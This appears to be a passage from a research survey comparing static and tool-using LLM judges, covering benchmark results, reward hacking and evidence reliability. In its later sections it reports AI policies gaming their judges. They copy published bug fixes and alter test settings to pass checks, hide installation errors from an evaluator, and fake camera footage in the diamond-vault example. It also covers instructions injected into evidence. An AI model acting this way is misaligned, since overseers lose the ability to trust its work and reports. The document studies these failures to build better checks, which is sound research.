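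| Judge | Tools | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge, 8B | Yes | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| RewardAgent, with ArmoRM | Yes | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
| Multi-Agent Verification, Qwen3-8B | No | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
| VerifiAgent, Qwen3-8B | Yes | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Themis, 7B | Yes | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| RRM, 7B | No | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
| RM-R1, 7B | No | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |
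| Think-RM, 7B | No | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |

On RM-Bench, TIR-Judge beats the best static reasoning judge by almost ten points, while the other four agentic systems score below all three static ones. On JudgeBench, RM-R1 scores one point higher than TIR-Judge.

That last comparison uses a miscopied score. The 66.7 belongs to a 4-billion-parameter version of TIR-Judge that scores answers one at a time, and the four subject scores listed with it match that model's row in the TIR-Judge paper. The 8B judge that scored 83.7 on RM-Bench scored 72.0 on JudgeBench, 4.3 points above RM-R1. With the correct score, TIR-Judge leads on all three benchmarks.

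You et al. took the scores for TIR-Judge and the three static judges from published tables. They ran the missing entries themselves with the developers' released code, and these appear to include every score for the other four systems. The static judges' scores match those in the TIR-Judge paper, for which Xu et al. ran the static judges themselves. So TIR-Judge's developers produced both sides of the most important comparison in the table.

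Two of the weak agentic entries also provide little evidence about checking. Multi-Agent Verification uses no tools and is static by the definition above. Themis does no better than guessing on any of the benchmarks, and its code tool needs unit tests that ordinary preference pairs don't include.

The underlying models differ too. For RewardAgent, the survey used Llama 3 8B and a small coding model in the checks. When Xu and colleagues ran the same system with Qwen3-8B, its score rose from 51.9 to 59.4 on JudgeBench and from 64.9 to 69.7 on RM-Bench. Changing the model raised the scores by five to eight points, which is more than the gaps between the three static judges.

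### The same model with and without code

Xu and colleagues also tested two general models with and without a Python interpreter, which removes the difference in models.

| Judge | Python | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 87.0 | 77.9 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 86.2 | 77.3 | 65.9 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero, trained from Qwen3-8B | On | 89.1 | 83.7 | 72.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 93.4 | 81.9 | 75.4 |
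| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 90.1 | 80.9 | 74.6 |

On RM-Bench, Qwen3-8B beats all three static judges in the survey, with no tools and no training as a judge. This base model therefore accounts for 4.0 points of TIR-Judge's 9.8-point lead over Think-RM. Training and the interpreter together account for the other 5.8.

With Python, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 74.8 to 78.0 percent on PPE Correctness but lost accuracy on each of the survey's three benchmarks. Its largest loss, from 80.0 to 69.5 percent, was on RM-Bench's programming pairs, where one would expect running code to help. Xu and colleagues trace such losses to a limit on tool calls, which the model sometimes reached without giving a proper verdict. Some of the loss therefore came from a poor setup, not bad evidence.

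### Does a well-trained judge need to check?

The survey can be read as showing that checking adds little once a judge is well trained, and the results of larger static judges support this reading. The 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 scores 83.9 on RM-Bench and 78.4 on JudgeBench. Without running any code, it matches TIR-Judge on one benchmark and beats it by 6.4 points on the other. A developer with enough computing power might therefore use a bigger model instead of adding checks.

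However, the picture changes when we split the scores by task. All but the second row of this table are parts of PPE Correctness.

| Task | TIR-Judge-Zero, 8B | RM-R1, 32B | RRM, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit constraints (IFEval) | 80.8 | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| Explicit constraints (IFBench) | 68.9 | 60.4 | 60.8 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 94.0 | 95.4 | 94.3 |
| Programming (MBPP-Plus) | 68.8 | 74.6 | 72.8 |
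| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 76.6 | 79.8 | 80.5 |
| Difficult science (GPQA) | 58.5 | 65.2 | 68.4 |

The small judge with an interpreter beats static judges four times its size by 8 to 21 points on constraints that a few lines of Python can check, such as a word count, but trails them by 7 to 10 points on science questions. If checking added little to a trained judge in general, the gap should not depend so much on the task.

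Part of TIR-Judge's lead on constraints may come from training on similar pairs, since its training data included about 3,300 of them. But Gemini 2.5 Flash had no such training, and its score on the IFEval pairs still rose from 75.0 to 84.0 percent when it could run code. Xu and colleagues' comparison with a judge trained without code execution also suggests that running code helps. So the first reading is false as a general claim, though it may be true of mathematics, where strong reasoning models already score about 95 percent.

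In the programming row, the judge that can run code is less accurate than the one that can't, even though running a program should be the best way to find its bugs. The judge has to invent its own tests, and a small model may miss the input that makes the program fail.

### Do the benchmarks need outside evidence?

The other reading is that these benchmarks can't show what checking is worth, because a judge can answer most of their questions from the supplied text. A mathematics problem and a complete solution contain everything needed to find the mistake, and whether to refuse a dangerous request depends on the developer's rules. No pair requires the judge to look at a file or a live web page. JudgeBench's knowledge questions may depend on a fact the judge has not learned, but TIR-Judge has no search engine to look it up with. Its success is evidence that checking helps when computation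 is missing, but the survey's table contains no strong test of whether it helps when evidence is missing.

Some parts of the benchmarks are too easy to show much improvement from checking. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o with a minimal prompt already scores above 97 percent on RewardBench's programming pairs, which leaves at most five errors to correct in each set of 164.

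But some interactive judges did worse than the models they were built on, which this reading can't explain. If outside evidence were merely unnecessary, looking for it would waste time but not lower accuracy. On RM-Bench, ArmoRM alone scores 67.7 in the TIR-Judge paper, while RewardAgent, which adds checks to ArmoRM, scores 64.9 in the survey. Qwen3-8B scores 69.3 when it grades answers one at a time, while VerifiAgent, built on the same model, scores 60.4. VerifiAgent did better than plain Qwen3-8B on RM-Bench's mathematics (80.0 versus 74.7) but far worse on chat (41.3 versus 64.1). Different teams ran these tests, so small gaps mean little. But the 23-point loss on chat probably means that a procedure for checking solutions is the wrong way to judge conversation.

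The benchmarks show the harm from checking badly but not the benefit of gathering evidence. OpenReward's results also fit this pattern, since its large lead on document-based answers nearly disappeared on older benchmarks.

### External validation tools

Findeis and colleagues chose tasks on which static judges perform poorly. In their system, a language model selects tools that suit the two answers. A fact checker splits an answer into individual claims and searches the web for each one. Two other tools run code, one to test programs and one to check arithmetic. A final call to the model uses the results to pick an answer. If no tool seems useful, the system falls back on an ordinary judge.

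They compared it with several static judges. The simplest asks GPT-4o which of two texts is better. A stronger one, ArenaHard, uses a longer prompt that tells the model to write its own answer before comparing the two texts.

The test of facts used pairs of long answers by GPT-4o mini, with one to three errors, such as a wrong date, inserted into one answer of each pair. Tools raised the accuracy of the simplest GPT-4o judge from 63 to 81 percent. The ArenaHard prompt reached 78 percent without tools and 80 percent with them. A better prompt therefore gave 15 of the 18 points that tools had added, without outside evidence. The dataset has 100 pairs, so the further gain from tools is about two pairs. Three human annotators picked the right answer 77 percent of the time when they did not call a tie.

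The gain was much larger on 310 difficult programming problems. Each pair contained a correct solution from the dataset and a failed attempt by GPT-4. ArenaHard chose the correct solution 38 percent of the time, while the system with tools chose it 72 percent. The static judges scored well below chance, presumably because they favored GPT-4's style. Reversing every choice made by the worst static judge, which scored 26 percent, would give 74 percent without running any code. The experiment shows that running code can overcome a strong bias, but the 72 percent score is weaker evidence that the system can find bugs.

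Results on mathematics were mixed. On 483 problems from the RewardMATH benchmark, tools raised ArenaHard's accuracy from 87.9 to 92.6 percent. On 116 grade-school problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the system with tools scored about 56 percent, lower than ArenaHard.

Tools did not help on ordinary tasks. With them, accuracy fell by up to two points on RewardBench's chat and safety pairs, and by up to nine on its simple programming pairs, where the static judges already made almost no errors. Findeis and colleagues examined 30 of the chat and safety cases that their system got wrong after using tools. In nine, it had chosen an unsuitable tool. For example, it fact-checked two replies to a dangerous request and chose the more accurate one over the refusal. In 18 of the 30, the static judge was also wrong.

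GPT-4o's accuracy stayed about the same or fell on all four datasets when it had a search tool and a code interpreter but not the rest of the system. With the ArenaHard prompt, it also often failed to give a verdict in a readable form. The benefit came from combining the tools with instructions on when and how to use them, so it is hard to credit either one alone, especially as the full system also makes many more calls to the model than a static judge does.

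### What a fair comparison would need

In a clean experiment, researchers would train two judges from the same base model on the same labeled pairs, one with tools and one without. They would let the static judge reason for as many tokens as the other spends on checking. Otherwise, a gain from extra reasoning could be mistaken for a gain from evidence.

The static judge would also receive all the evidence the interactive judge had collected. If it then did equally well, the interactive judge's advantage would come from the evidence. If it still did worse, the interactive judge would also have learned to use evidence better.

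Next, the researchers would sort the test items. Experts could label each item twice, first from the supplied material with a calculator and plenty of time, and then with full access to the web or the machine. An item is unsettled if the experts could decide it only with that access. For these items, the researchers could ask the judge the underlying question beforehand, much as Krumdick and colleagues did, to find out whether it could already answer correctly. The two readings then predict different results.

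| Item | If checking adds little to a trained judge | If its value depends on the item |
|---|---|---|
| The text settles it easily | No gain | No gain |
| The text settles it after difficult computation | No gain | Gain from running code |
| The text does not settle it, but the judge knows the fact | No gain | Little gain |
| The text does not settle it, and the judge doesn't know | No gain | Gain from search or inspection |

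If tools correct 10 percent of verdicts and make another 5 percent wrong, accuracy rises by five points. Researchers would need about 460 items per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that gain at the usual level of significance. JudgeBench has 620 pairs across four subjects, an average of 155 per subject.

Of the published studies, Xu and colleagues' comes closest to comparing judges with equal training, since both of its judges had the same base model and data. But it covers only code execution, and it sorts items by subject rather than by what can be determined from the text. The AgentV-RL results isolate the effect of Python in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues also tested their procedure before any training, and it improved results on Gaokao2023 by up to 2.6 points.

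VAGEN provides the best comparison for missing evidence because it tests the same prompted model with and without live tools. ARM-Thinker's similar test had no matched judge trained without tools. Kumar et al.'s test with and without the source measures how much the right evidence helps when the judge doesn't have to find it. You et al. recommend more tests in which judges can inspect the state an agent leaves behind, and cite AJ-Bench as an example. Such tests could include items that a judge can't settle from the record alone, which the three standard benchmarks almost entirely lack.

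## What happens when a model is trained against each kind of judge

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an experiment in which Christiano and others at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The reward model learned from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The evaluators couldn't judge depth from the clips. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate.

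Clips of an untrained hand would probably not have revealed the problem, because a hand that moves at random seldom lines up with the camera and the object. A fixed test set has the same weakness. It measures how often a judge errs on answers collected earlier, but training changes which answers the policy writes. Suppose one kind of wrong answer makes up one in 1,000 answers in the test set. A judge accepts all of these and is right about 95 percent of the time on the rest. The fault lowers its measured accuracy by only about a tenth of a percentage point. If training leads the policy to write that kind of answer half the time, the same judge is right only about 48 percent of the time.

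A judge with high test accuracy can still damage the model trained against it. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that beat a model nine times its size on RM-Bench. Training a language model against this judge weakened some of the model's other capabilities, and a further round of training restored 81 percent of the loss. The loss may not have been reward hacking, since a model can also lose habits that training doesn't reward. In the same project, training on automatically checked tasks raised the share of Indian-language reading questions that the model answered in English from 8.7 to 91.7 percent, because the rewards didn't depend on the language of the answer.

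### An evaluator who sees only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyze training with an evaluator who sees only part of each run. Let G be the true value of a run and G_obs the value the evaluator expects after seeing that part. Training maximizes the average of G_obs. The evaluator can err in two directions:

overestimation: E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

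underestimation: E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

Lang and colleagues compare the policy that training produces with the policy that has the highest true value. The trained policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it looks better to the evaluator and its average overestimation error, E⁺, is higher. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error, E⁻, and its true value are both lower, because it gives up true value to make its good work visible.

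This example adapts one of theirs, with invented numbers. An agent has to install a software package, and the installation fails half the time. A success is worth 6 to the user. A failure is worth −2 if the error appears in the log and −4 if the agent suppresses the message, because the user then doesn't know that something is broken. The evaluator sees only the log. An empty log means either that the agent did nothing, which is worth 0, or that it hid a failure. The evaluator assigns a 25 percent probability to a hidden failure, so it values an empty log at 0.25 × (−4) = −1.

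| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 2 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 |
| Does nothing | 0 | −1 |

Training therefore teaches the agent to hide errors, which is an example of deceptive inflation. The evaluator overestimates half of the resulting runs by 3, so the average E⁺ is 1.5, compared with 0 for the honest policy. The agent no longer gains by hiding errors once the evaluator thinks a run with an empty log is more than 50 percent likely to have failed.

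More suspicion does not always help, though. Suppose that a successful installation now leaves an empty log unless the agent asks for a detailed one. A success is worth 6 with an empty log but only 4 with a detailed one, because the user dislikes the detail. Failures always show an error and are worth −2. A suspicious evaluator, who thinks an empty log has a 10 percent chance of being a success, values it at 0.6. Installing quietly is worth 2 on average but seems to be worth −0.7, while installing with a detailed log is worth 1 and is valued correctly. Training therefore picks the detailed log, which is overjustification. If the evaluator instead gives an empty log a 50 percent chance of being a success, the empty log seems to be worth 3, and the agent scores best by not installing anything. No amount of trust makes the quiet installation look best, because doing nothing always leaves an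 empty log and installing sometimes leaves an error.

Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only ways for training to go wrong in this setting. The difference G_obs − G always equals E⁺ − E⁻, so on average

apparent value = true value + E⁺ − E⁻

If the trained policy looks better than the best policy but is actually worse, overestimation minus underestimation (E⁺ − E⁻) must be larger for the trained policy. This means the evaluator overestimates the trained policy more than the best policy, or underestimates it less. The proof assumes that the same run always shows the evaluator the same things, and that training has unlimited comparisons and finds the policy with the highest apparent value.

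Their evaluator is a person, but the argument depends only on what the evaluator sees and believes, so it also applies to a static judge. It applies to an interactive judge too, unless the judge's checks reveal everything that matters. A judge that checked the machine for the package would remove the fault in the first example, but a policy could still exploit anything the judge didn't check.

The problem disappears if the evaluator knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly about it, a case Lang and colleagues call unrealistic. An evaluator who knew that the agent always hides failures would value an empty log at −4. But the policy changes during training, so a judge with fixed beliefs will become wrong about it. Lang and colleagues also tried telling the learning algorithm what the evaluator couldn't see. This produced the best policy in three of four small tests, though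 they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the evaluator's choices didn't contain enough information to identify the right reward.

### Web pages judged by their code and by their behavior

A static judge of web pages can read the code and look at screenshots, but it can't press a button to find out whether it works. *The Verification Horizon* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team trained coding models against static judges and against one that uses the page.

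The team's static judge scores each page against a checklist of about 26 items. The team tested it on 671 tasks and eight models, and the reported correlation with human ratings implies that it put 24 or 25 of the 28 pairs of models in the right order. A stricter prompt or more reasoning did not change the ranking. But the judge agreed with people on only 34 to 41 percent of 15,698 comparisons between individual pages. Ties may explain part of this, since without them random guessing would be right half the time. The team tried two models as the judge, and the one that ranked the eight models more accurately was worse at comparing individual pages. Errors on single pages, like the flipped verdicts in OSReward, can cancel out in a ranking but still distort training.

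When static judges provided the reward in reinforcement learning, the policy learned to write longer and longer CSS and JavaScript, the code that controls a page's appearance and behavior. The extra code raised its score without a matching improvement in the page.

The interactive judge starts with a planner, which reads the user's request and a description of the page's controls, then writes a complete list of clicks, scrolls and key presses. A program carries out the list in a real browser and records the screen, the changes to the page and any error messages. Finally, a judge model scores the source code and frames from the recording against the checklist. The planner writes the whole list in advance because choosing each action after seeing the result of the last one takes more computation and lets errors build up. However, with a fixed list, an unexpected pop-up can make the remaining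 clicks miss their targets.

Training with the interactive judge led to higher test scores than training with either of two static judges, and code length stayed stable. The team attributes this to a reward based on how the page behaves instead of on its source code. That can't be the whole explanation, because the interactive judge also reads the source code and could reward length too. Perhaps the recording limits any reward for length, since a judge is less likely to give credit for a long menu script if the video shows that the menu doesn't open.

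The team also used the interactive judge to filter training data. The judge picked the best of four pages for each prompt, and the team fine-tuned an intermediate version of Qwen3.7-Plus on the chosen pages. The model's score rose from 78 to 84 on a benchmark with human ratings and from 1509 to 1545 on an automated one. These results compare the model before and after fine-tuning, so they don't show how much of the gain came from interaction.

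In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) separated code from behavior more completely. They trained reward models from the same 9-billion-parameter base on about 20,000 human choices between websites. One type saw only the code, and the other saw only a recording of an agent using the site. On 6,858 newer pairs, the code model agreed with people 69.7 percent of the time, and the recording model 69.0 percent when a capable agent had made the recordings.

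Chi and colleagues then trained the same policy once with each type of reward. To reduce costs, they made the recordings with a simple program that clicked buttons and filled in text fields at random. This system is interactive only in the weakest sense, like a fixed retrieval pipeline.

Although the two types of reward model had similar test accuracy, they produced different policies. The policy trained with the reward model that judged recordings wrote 35.7 percent less code than the one trained with the reward model that judged code, and 88.5 percent of its sites built successfully, compared with 81.3 percent for the other policy. Both training runs had the same penalties for sites that failed to build or display, so the penalties don't explain the difference in build rates. Shorter programs may build more often because they have fewer places for errors.

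Each policy scored higher on the reward model it had trained against, so neutral measures such as build success matter. Chi and colleagues also used an automated judge to compare the sites with those of the policy before training. Among sites that built and displayed, training on recordings raised the win rate by 6.72 percentage points over that earlier policy. The paper describes the sites from the policies trained on recordings and on code as comparable in quality. Chi and colleagues ran each type of training only once, for 35 steps, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

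### Passing the tests without fixing the bug

Policies also exploit checks that run a program's tests. In another part of *The Verification Horizon*, agents fix bugs in real software projects and earn a reward if the project's tests pass. Some tests don't match the task. One instruction consisted of the words "do-while loop", but the tests also required operators that it didn't mention. Another test accepted only a misspelled output message. The team built an interactive judge that explores each project and filters out such tasks. Training on the remaining tasks improved results on two benchmarks and left results on a third benchmark about the same.

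A good test can still reward the wrong behavior, because it examines the final code and not how the agent arrived at it. Many of these bugs already have a published fix, which the agent can copy. The team had tried to prevent this by deleting later changes from each project's history and by cutting off the network for tasks that didn't need it. After that, agents that searched the history or altered the test settings passed less often than average. But agents that retrieved a copy of the solution passed 72 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for all runs. (Agents may alter test settings mainly when a task is hard, so their low pass rate doesn't prove that the trick had stopped working.)

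The team then added a monitor that reads the full log of each run, including commands, network access and edited files, and penalizes known shortcuts. Another agent regularly reviews new runs and adds any shortcuts it finds to the monitor's list. The table shows the average percentage of tasks on three benchmarks.

| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests, no shortcut detected | 40.22 | 60.53 |
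| Passes the tests, shortcut detected | 28.57 | 0.56 |
| Passes the tests, total | 68.79 | 61.09 |

The monitored policy scores almost eight points lower when only the tests count. But without the monitor, more than 40 percent of the passing runs involved a detected shortcut. The team credits the improvement to both the monitor and its filter for bad tasks, although this comparison changes only the monitor.

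The evaluation also uses the monitor to classify runs as clean. If the policy learned a shortcut that isn't on the list, runs that succeeded by using it would appear in the first row of the table. The 20-point rise in clean results may therefore include some undetected reward hacking, and an independent review of the passing runs would be better evidence.

### Which faults a policy finds

A judge may have many faults that a policy never exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which faults a policy would exploit first. Their static judges compare answers to mathematics problems with reference answers. Some accept certain kinds of answer that contain no mathematics.

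Training can reinforce an empty answer only if the policy sometimes writes it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates. Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of one kind of empty answer, which the policy writes once in 1,000 attempts. In 10,000 attempts, these answers earn about 9 rewards. The judge accepts only 30 percent of a second kind, but the policy writes it once in 50 attempts, so it earns about 60 rewards. The policy should exploit the second kind first, even though the judge rejects it more often.

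To test this, the researchers fine-tuned a small policy to write 14 kinds of empty answer at different rates, then trained it against seven judges. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of 36 runs. Multiplying the rate at which the policy wrote each kind of empty answer by the rate at which the judge accepted it predicted the first exploited fault in all 12, while the acceptance rate alone predicted it in 6. Exploitation happened only on hard problems, where the policy earns few rewards for genuine answers and the reward for an accepted empty answer stands out.

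Higher accuracy did not always make a judge safer. In one pair of related judges, the policy on hard problems exploited the judge with 97.9 percent accuracy on ordinary answers in all three runs, but exploited the one with 93.3 percent accuracy in one run of three. One static judge that accepted almost no empty answers was never exploited, so a judge doesn't need tools to resist this kind of hacking.

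Fixing one of a judge's faults gave little protection when others remained. In two runs, the researchers added a rule to reject the kind of answer the policy had exploited first. The policy exploited another kind instead, after a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

These results come from a single small policy with planted faults. Without planting, the policy wrote answers with these faults too rarely to learn from them, and it exploited nothing in 300 steps. A larger policy trained for longer may find faults other than the planted ones.

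### Resisting reward hacking or moving it elsewhere

Interaction might make a judge resistant to reward hacking, or it might only replace one exploitable fault with another. The best evidence for resistance is that code length stayed under control in two projects with quite different interactive judges. An experiment without training also suggests that interaction helps. Chi and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna repair broken games and decide for itself whether each repair had worked. After five attempts, it had fixed 75.5 percent of the faults when it could play the games and 55.4 percent when it could only read the code. A stronger model determined these success rates, and Luna's own verdicts were closer to that model's when Luna could play.

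The way Lyu and colleagues predict exploitation suggests why both claims can be true. A check makes the judge less likely to accept faults that the check can reveal, so a long script for a menu that doesn't open gets a lower reward. It doesn't reduce acceptance of faults it can't reveal, and the policy can turn to those if exploiting them is easier than doing the task. In the Qwen team's bug-fixing tasks, for example, agents could still gain by looking up the answer after the team had blocked several shortcuts within the project.

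A judge that watches recordings may be most vulnerable to pages that look good at first. In a separate test on games, Chi and colleagues trained reward models on recordings of different lengths. The reward model agreed with people 64.4 percent of the time with only the first frame, 67.8 percent with four frames, and 69.3 percent with 26. Guessing would score 50 percent, so the first frame alone provided about three-quarters of the 26-frame model's advantage over chance. A policy could therefore raise its score by polishing the opening screen while neglecting what comes later. People seem to give the opening screen a lot of weight too, but they would notice if the rest of the game didn't work.

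How a judge chooses its checks also affects what the policy learns. Suppose a website has ten functions and the judge can test three. If it always tests the same three, the policy can leave the other seven broken without losing any reward. If it picks three at random, it will detect a single broken function only 30 percent of the time, but it will almost always detect a fault when seven are broken. Random checks therefore give the policy some incentive to make every function work. A judge that plans its checks intelligently may find more faults in any one site, but if its plans are predictable, the policy may learn to exploit them.

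Interactive judges can also fail in ways that static judges can't. The Qwen team built an evaluator for entire software projects and found that it sometimes repaired the code before grading it, or ran the tests that came with the project instead of writing its own. Both errors inflate the score of a broken project. *The Verification Horizon* reports that better instructions made the evaluator more accurate. When the team then used it to select training data, the resulting model scored 23.5, compared with 21.6 for a model trained on a random selection of the same size.

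Interaction seems to resist hacking that the judge's checks can expose, but there is good reason to expect policies to exploit faults those checks miss. Interaction still helps if exploiting the remaining faults is harder than doing the task. The Qwen team goes further and concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as policies improve, so developers must keep updating their judges. The strongest evidence for this comes from the bug-fixing experiments, where new shortcuts kept appearing.

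Nobody has yet tested an interactive judge of web pages hard enough to show how well it resists exploitation. In the Qwen team's bug-fixing run without the monitor, clean performance collapsed only late in training, while the pass rate stayed high. Chi and colleagues' 35 steps may have been too few for their policy to learn to exploit gaps in the judge's checks. A better test would train for much longer and have people use the finished sites at regular intervals, including the parts the judge never clicked.

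## How checking goes wrong, what it costs and what it cannot settle

A judge that checks can still misread what it finds, and the policy may have altered the evidence. Checks also take time and money, and for some questions no check exists.

### Misreading the right evidence

Developers of fact-checking systems put much of their effort into search, but many errors occur after the evidence has been found. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced the evidence for 293 claims from source to verdict, using a model with 9 billion parameters as the judge. In the first test, the system searched small collections of passages that human annotators had used, so the evidence was easy to find. The system still got 78 claims wrong. The collection contained evidence for 62 of these, and the judge had received all of that evidence for 56 of the 62.

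A judge can reach the right conclusion in its notes and still enter the wrong verdict. In one case, the judge received the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions to the country, and a sentence stating that the holiday honors them. It wrote that the claim was refuted, then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because the verdict contradicted the notes, a program changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong. In all five errors of this kind, taking the verdict from the notes would have given the right answer. Eight of ten judges, including one with 122 billion parameters, made similar errors when they read fixed sets of evidence. None of the ten was a frontier model, so stronger judges may make fewer.

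Procedures that let the model ask follow-up questions or choose its own searches used two to nine times as many model calls as a single search, but did not consistently improve accuracy. There was little room for improvement in this test, since the single search had already found complete evidence for 226 of 228 claims. In a harder test, where the same model searched all of Wikipedia or a large archive of web pages, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points, and extra searching did not reliably recover the loss. An agent that chose its own searches scored 42 percent on real-world claims, compared with 36 percent for a single search, but 100 claims were too few to confirm a difference of that size.

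### Looking in the wrong place

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 44 runs in which a verifier approved something it should have rejected. The original mistake was a wrong decision in 16 runs, a fabrication in 16, corruption of information passed between agents in six, a misread observation in four and a faulty task description in two. These mistakes call for different checks. Rerunning the tests can expose broken code, but it won't reveal that the agent was working from the wrong task description.

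Some faults show only when a judge compares two records. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, planted faults in the records of a personal assistant agent's work. In one type, the agent carried out an action that should have changed the user's data, but the data stayed the same. An existing judge, Gandalf, could inspect both the data and the full log, yet it flagged these faulty runs slightly less often than sound versions of the same runs.

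Sanayei and colleagues' own judge, Sauron, must cite a source for every claim it makes about a run. A separate component opens the source and rejects the claim if the source doesn't support it. If Sauron claims that an account lookup returned $200 but the log shows $250, it can't use that claim in a verdict. Across 13 types of fault, Sauron flagged 97 percent of the faulty runs and 2 percent of the sound ones. Gandalf, given the full log, flagged 74 percent of the faulty runs and 7 percent of the sound ones.

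Most of Sauron's advantage came from its access to the log. In a smaller test, it scored 0.96 on F1, a measure that falls when a judge misses failures or raises false alarms. Its score dropped by 0.15 without the log, but by only 0.03 without the separate check of its claims. Sanayei and colleagues built both the judge and the set of planted faults, so an independent test would be useful.

### Checking when there is no need

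Models without suitable training can become less accurate when given tools, as ARM-Thinker's base model did. Training can also lead a model to overuse tools. *Act Wisely* (Yan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in models that answer questions about images, and reports that its training method reduced the rate of tool use from 98 percent to 2 percent while accuracy rose.

The method trains for accuracy and economy separately. A correct answer after T tool calls earns an economy score of 1/(T + 1), and training compares it only with other correct answers to the same question. Suppose four attempts are correct, with zero, one, one and three calls. They score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, for an average of 0.56. Only the attempt without tools scores above the average, so training favors it. Wrong answers get no credit for economy, so the model can't gain by giving up early.

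Rewarding economy too heavily lowers accuracy. On questions that require reasoning about charts, accuracy was 51.0 percent without the economy score and 54.1 percent with the best weight. When Yan and colleagues raised that weight by a third, accuracy fell to 51.5 percent.

OpenReward had the opposite problem. Its judge stopped searching when it was rewarded only for the verdict. The difference may come from the tasks. A model can answer many questions about an image by looking at it once, while OpenReward's pairs often depended on documents the judge hadn't seen. Whether to encourage or discourage tool use therefore depends on how often a check would correct the verdict.

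### Tools that leave out their limits

Even the right check can return a misleading result. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research assistant for a historical archive. The archive has 4,772 documents dated 1920, but the search tool returned at most 20, with the message "Found 20 document(s)". An agent could easily conclude that there were only 20, and a judge reading the same output would agree.

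To measure the effect, Jeffries wrote 30 false answers of this general kind and showed them to three judges. The judges accepted the false answers 90 times out of 90 when the tool's output omitted its limits, and rejected them every time when the output stated those limits. For another type of error, in which an answer gave a document's number as the number of a scanned page, clearer wording reduced acceptance only from 60 to 47 percent.

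The judges' verdicts also depended on what they were asked. In a further test, Jeffries used 46 false answers that agents had written. Judges that saw only the tool's output accepted nearly all of them. When the missing facts were added, judges still accepted 61 percent if asked whether the answer was supported, but none if asked whether it was correct.

The judges in these tests did not run the searches, but repeating them would have returned the same text. To check that text, a judge would need a different source, such as a direct count of the records in the database.

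### Evidence that the policy can alter

The archive's search tool misled its users by accident. Training can also teach a policy to produce misleading evidence. For example, the simulated robot hand learned to move between the camera and the object.

Evidence is a safe basis for rewards only if it is independent of the policy, meaning that the policy can change the result of a check only by changing the fact the check is meant to reveal. For example, an agent should be able to make the check for a saved file pass by saving the file properly. If it can also make the check pass by writing a false entry in a log, the evidence is not independent.

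In the earlier example of the coding agent, 70 percent of runs were sound, and passing a check with a 5 percent error rate raised the probability that a run was sound to 0.98. Suppose the agent now disguises half of its failed runs so well that they always pass. The check then passes 52.5 percent of failed runs instead of 5 percent, and a pass raises the probability only to 0.81. If the agent disguises every failed run, a pass leaves the probability at about 0.69, which is no better than having no check.

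Repeating a check doesn't help if it reads the same altered file each time. Several checks help more if the agent would have to alter several separate things to pass them all. A record that the agent can't write to is better still. For example, a bank's record of a payment is better evidence than a receipt in the agent's own folder.

The problem becomes much harder if the policy might have altered every available sensor. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People judge its work from camera footage, so it can earn a high score either by protecting the diamond or by placing a picture of it in front of the camera after a theft. Its internal computations may contain the information that the diamond is gone, and the report is about how people could extract that information.

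One approach is to train a "reporter", a model that reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. But people have to supply the correct answers for training, and they rely on the footage. A reporter that predicts what a person would conclude from the footage would fit those answers as well as one that reports what the system has represented internally. Their answers differ only when the footage is misleading, and people can't label those cases correctly. Training therefore gives no clear reason to expect the reporter that reports the system's internal representation. Much the same problem arises for an interactive judge if the policy controls everything the judge's tools can reach.

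*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) addresses a narrower problem that may be easier to solve. If the diamond is really there, many details of the footage fit together because they have a common cause. If a system has faked the footage, they fit together for some other reason, and a method might detect the difference. A single yes-or-no reading has too little structure for this, but one video can have enough. The paper describes this hope as quite speculative and expresses no confidence that reliable detection is always possible.

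### Instructions hidden in the evidence

A web page or file can also contain instructions addressed to the judge, which is called prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and its evidence as text in the same context, so it may follow a sentence in a retrieved page as if the developer had written it. False evidence can mislead a judge about a particular fact, but an injected instruction can also change how the judge grades everything else or what it does with its tools.

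Static judges face this risk too, because an answer can contain text written to influence the judge. But an interactive judge usually reads more material from strangers, and an attacker can also misuse its tools. If the policy can edit the files that the judge opens, training could reward the policy for putting such text in them.

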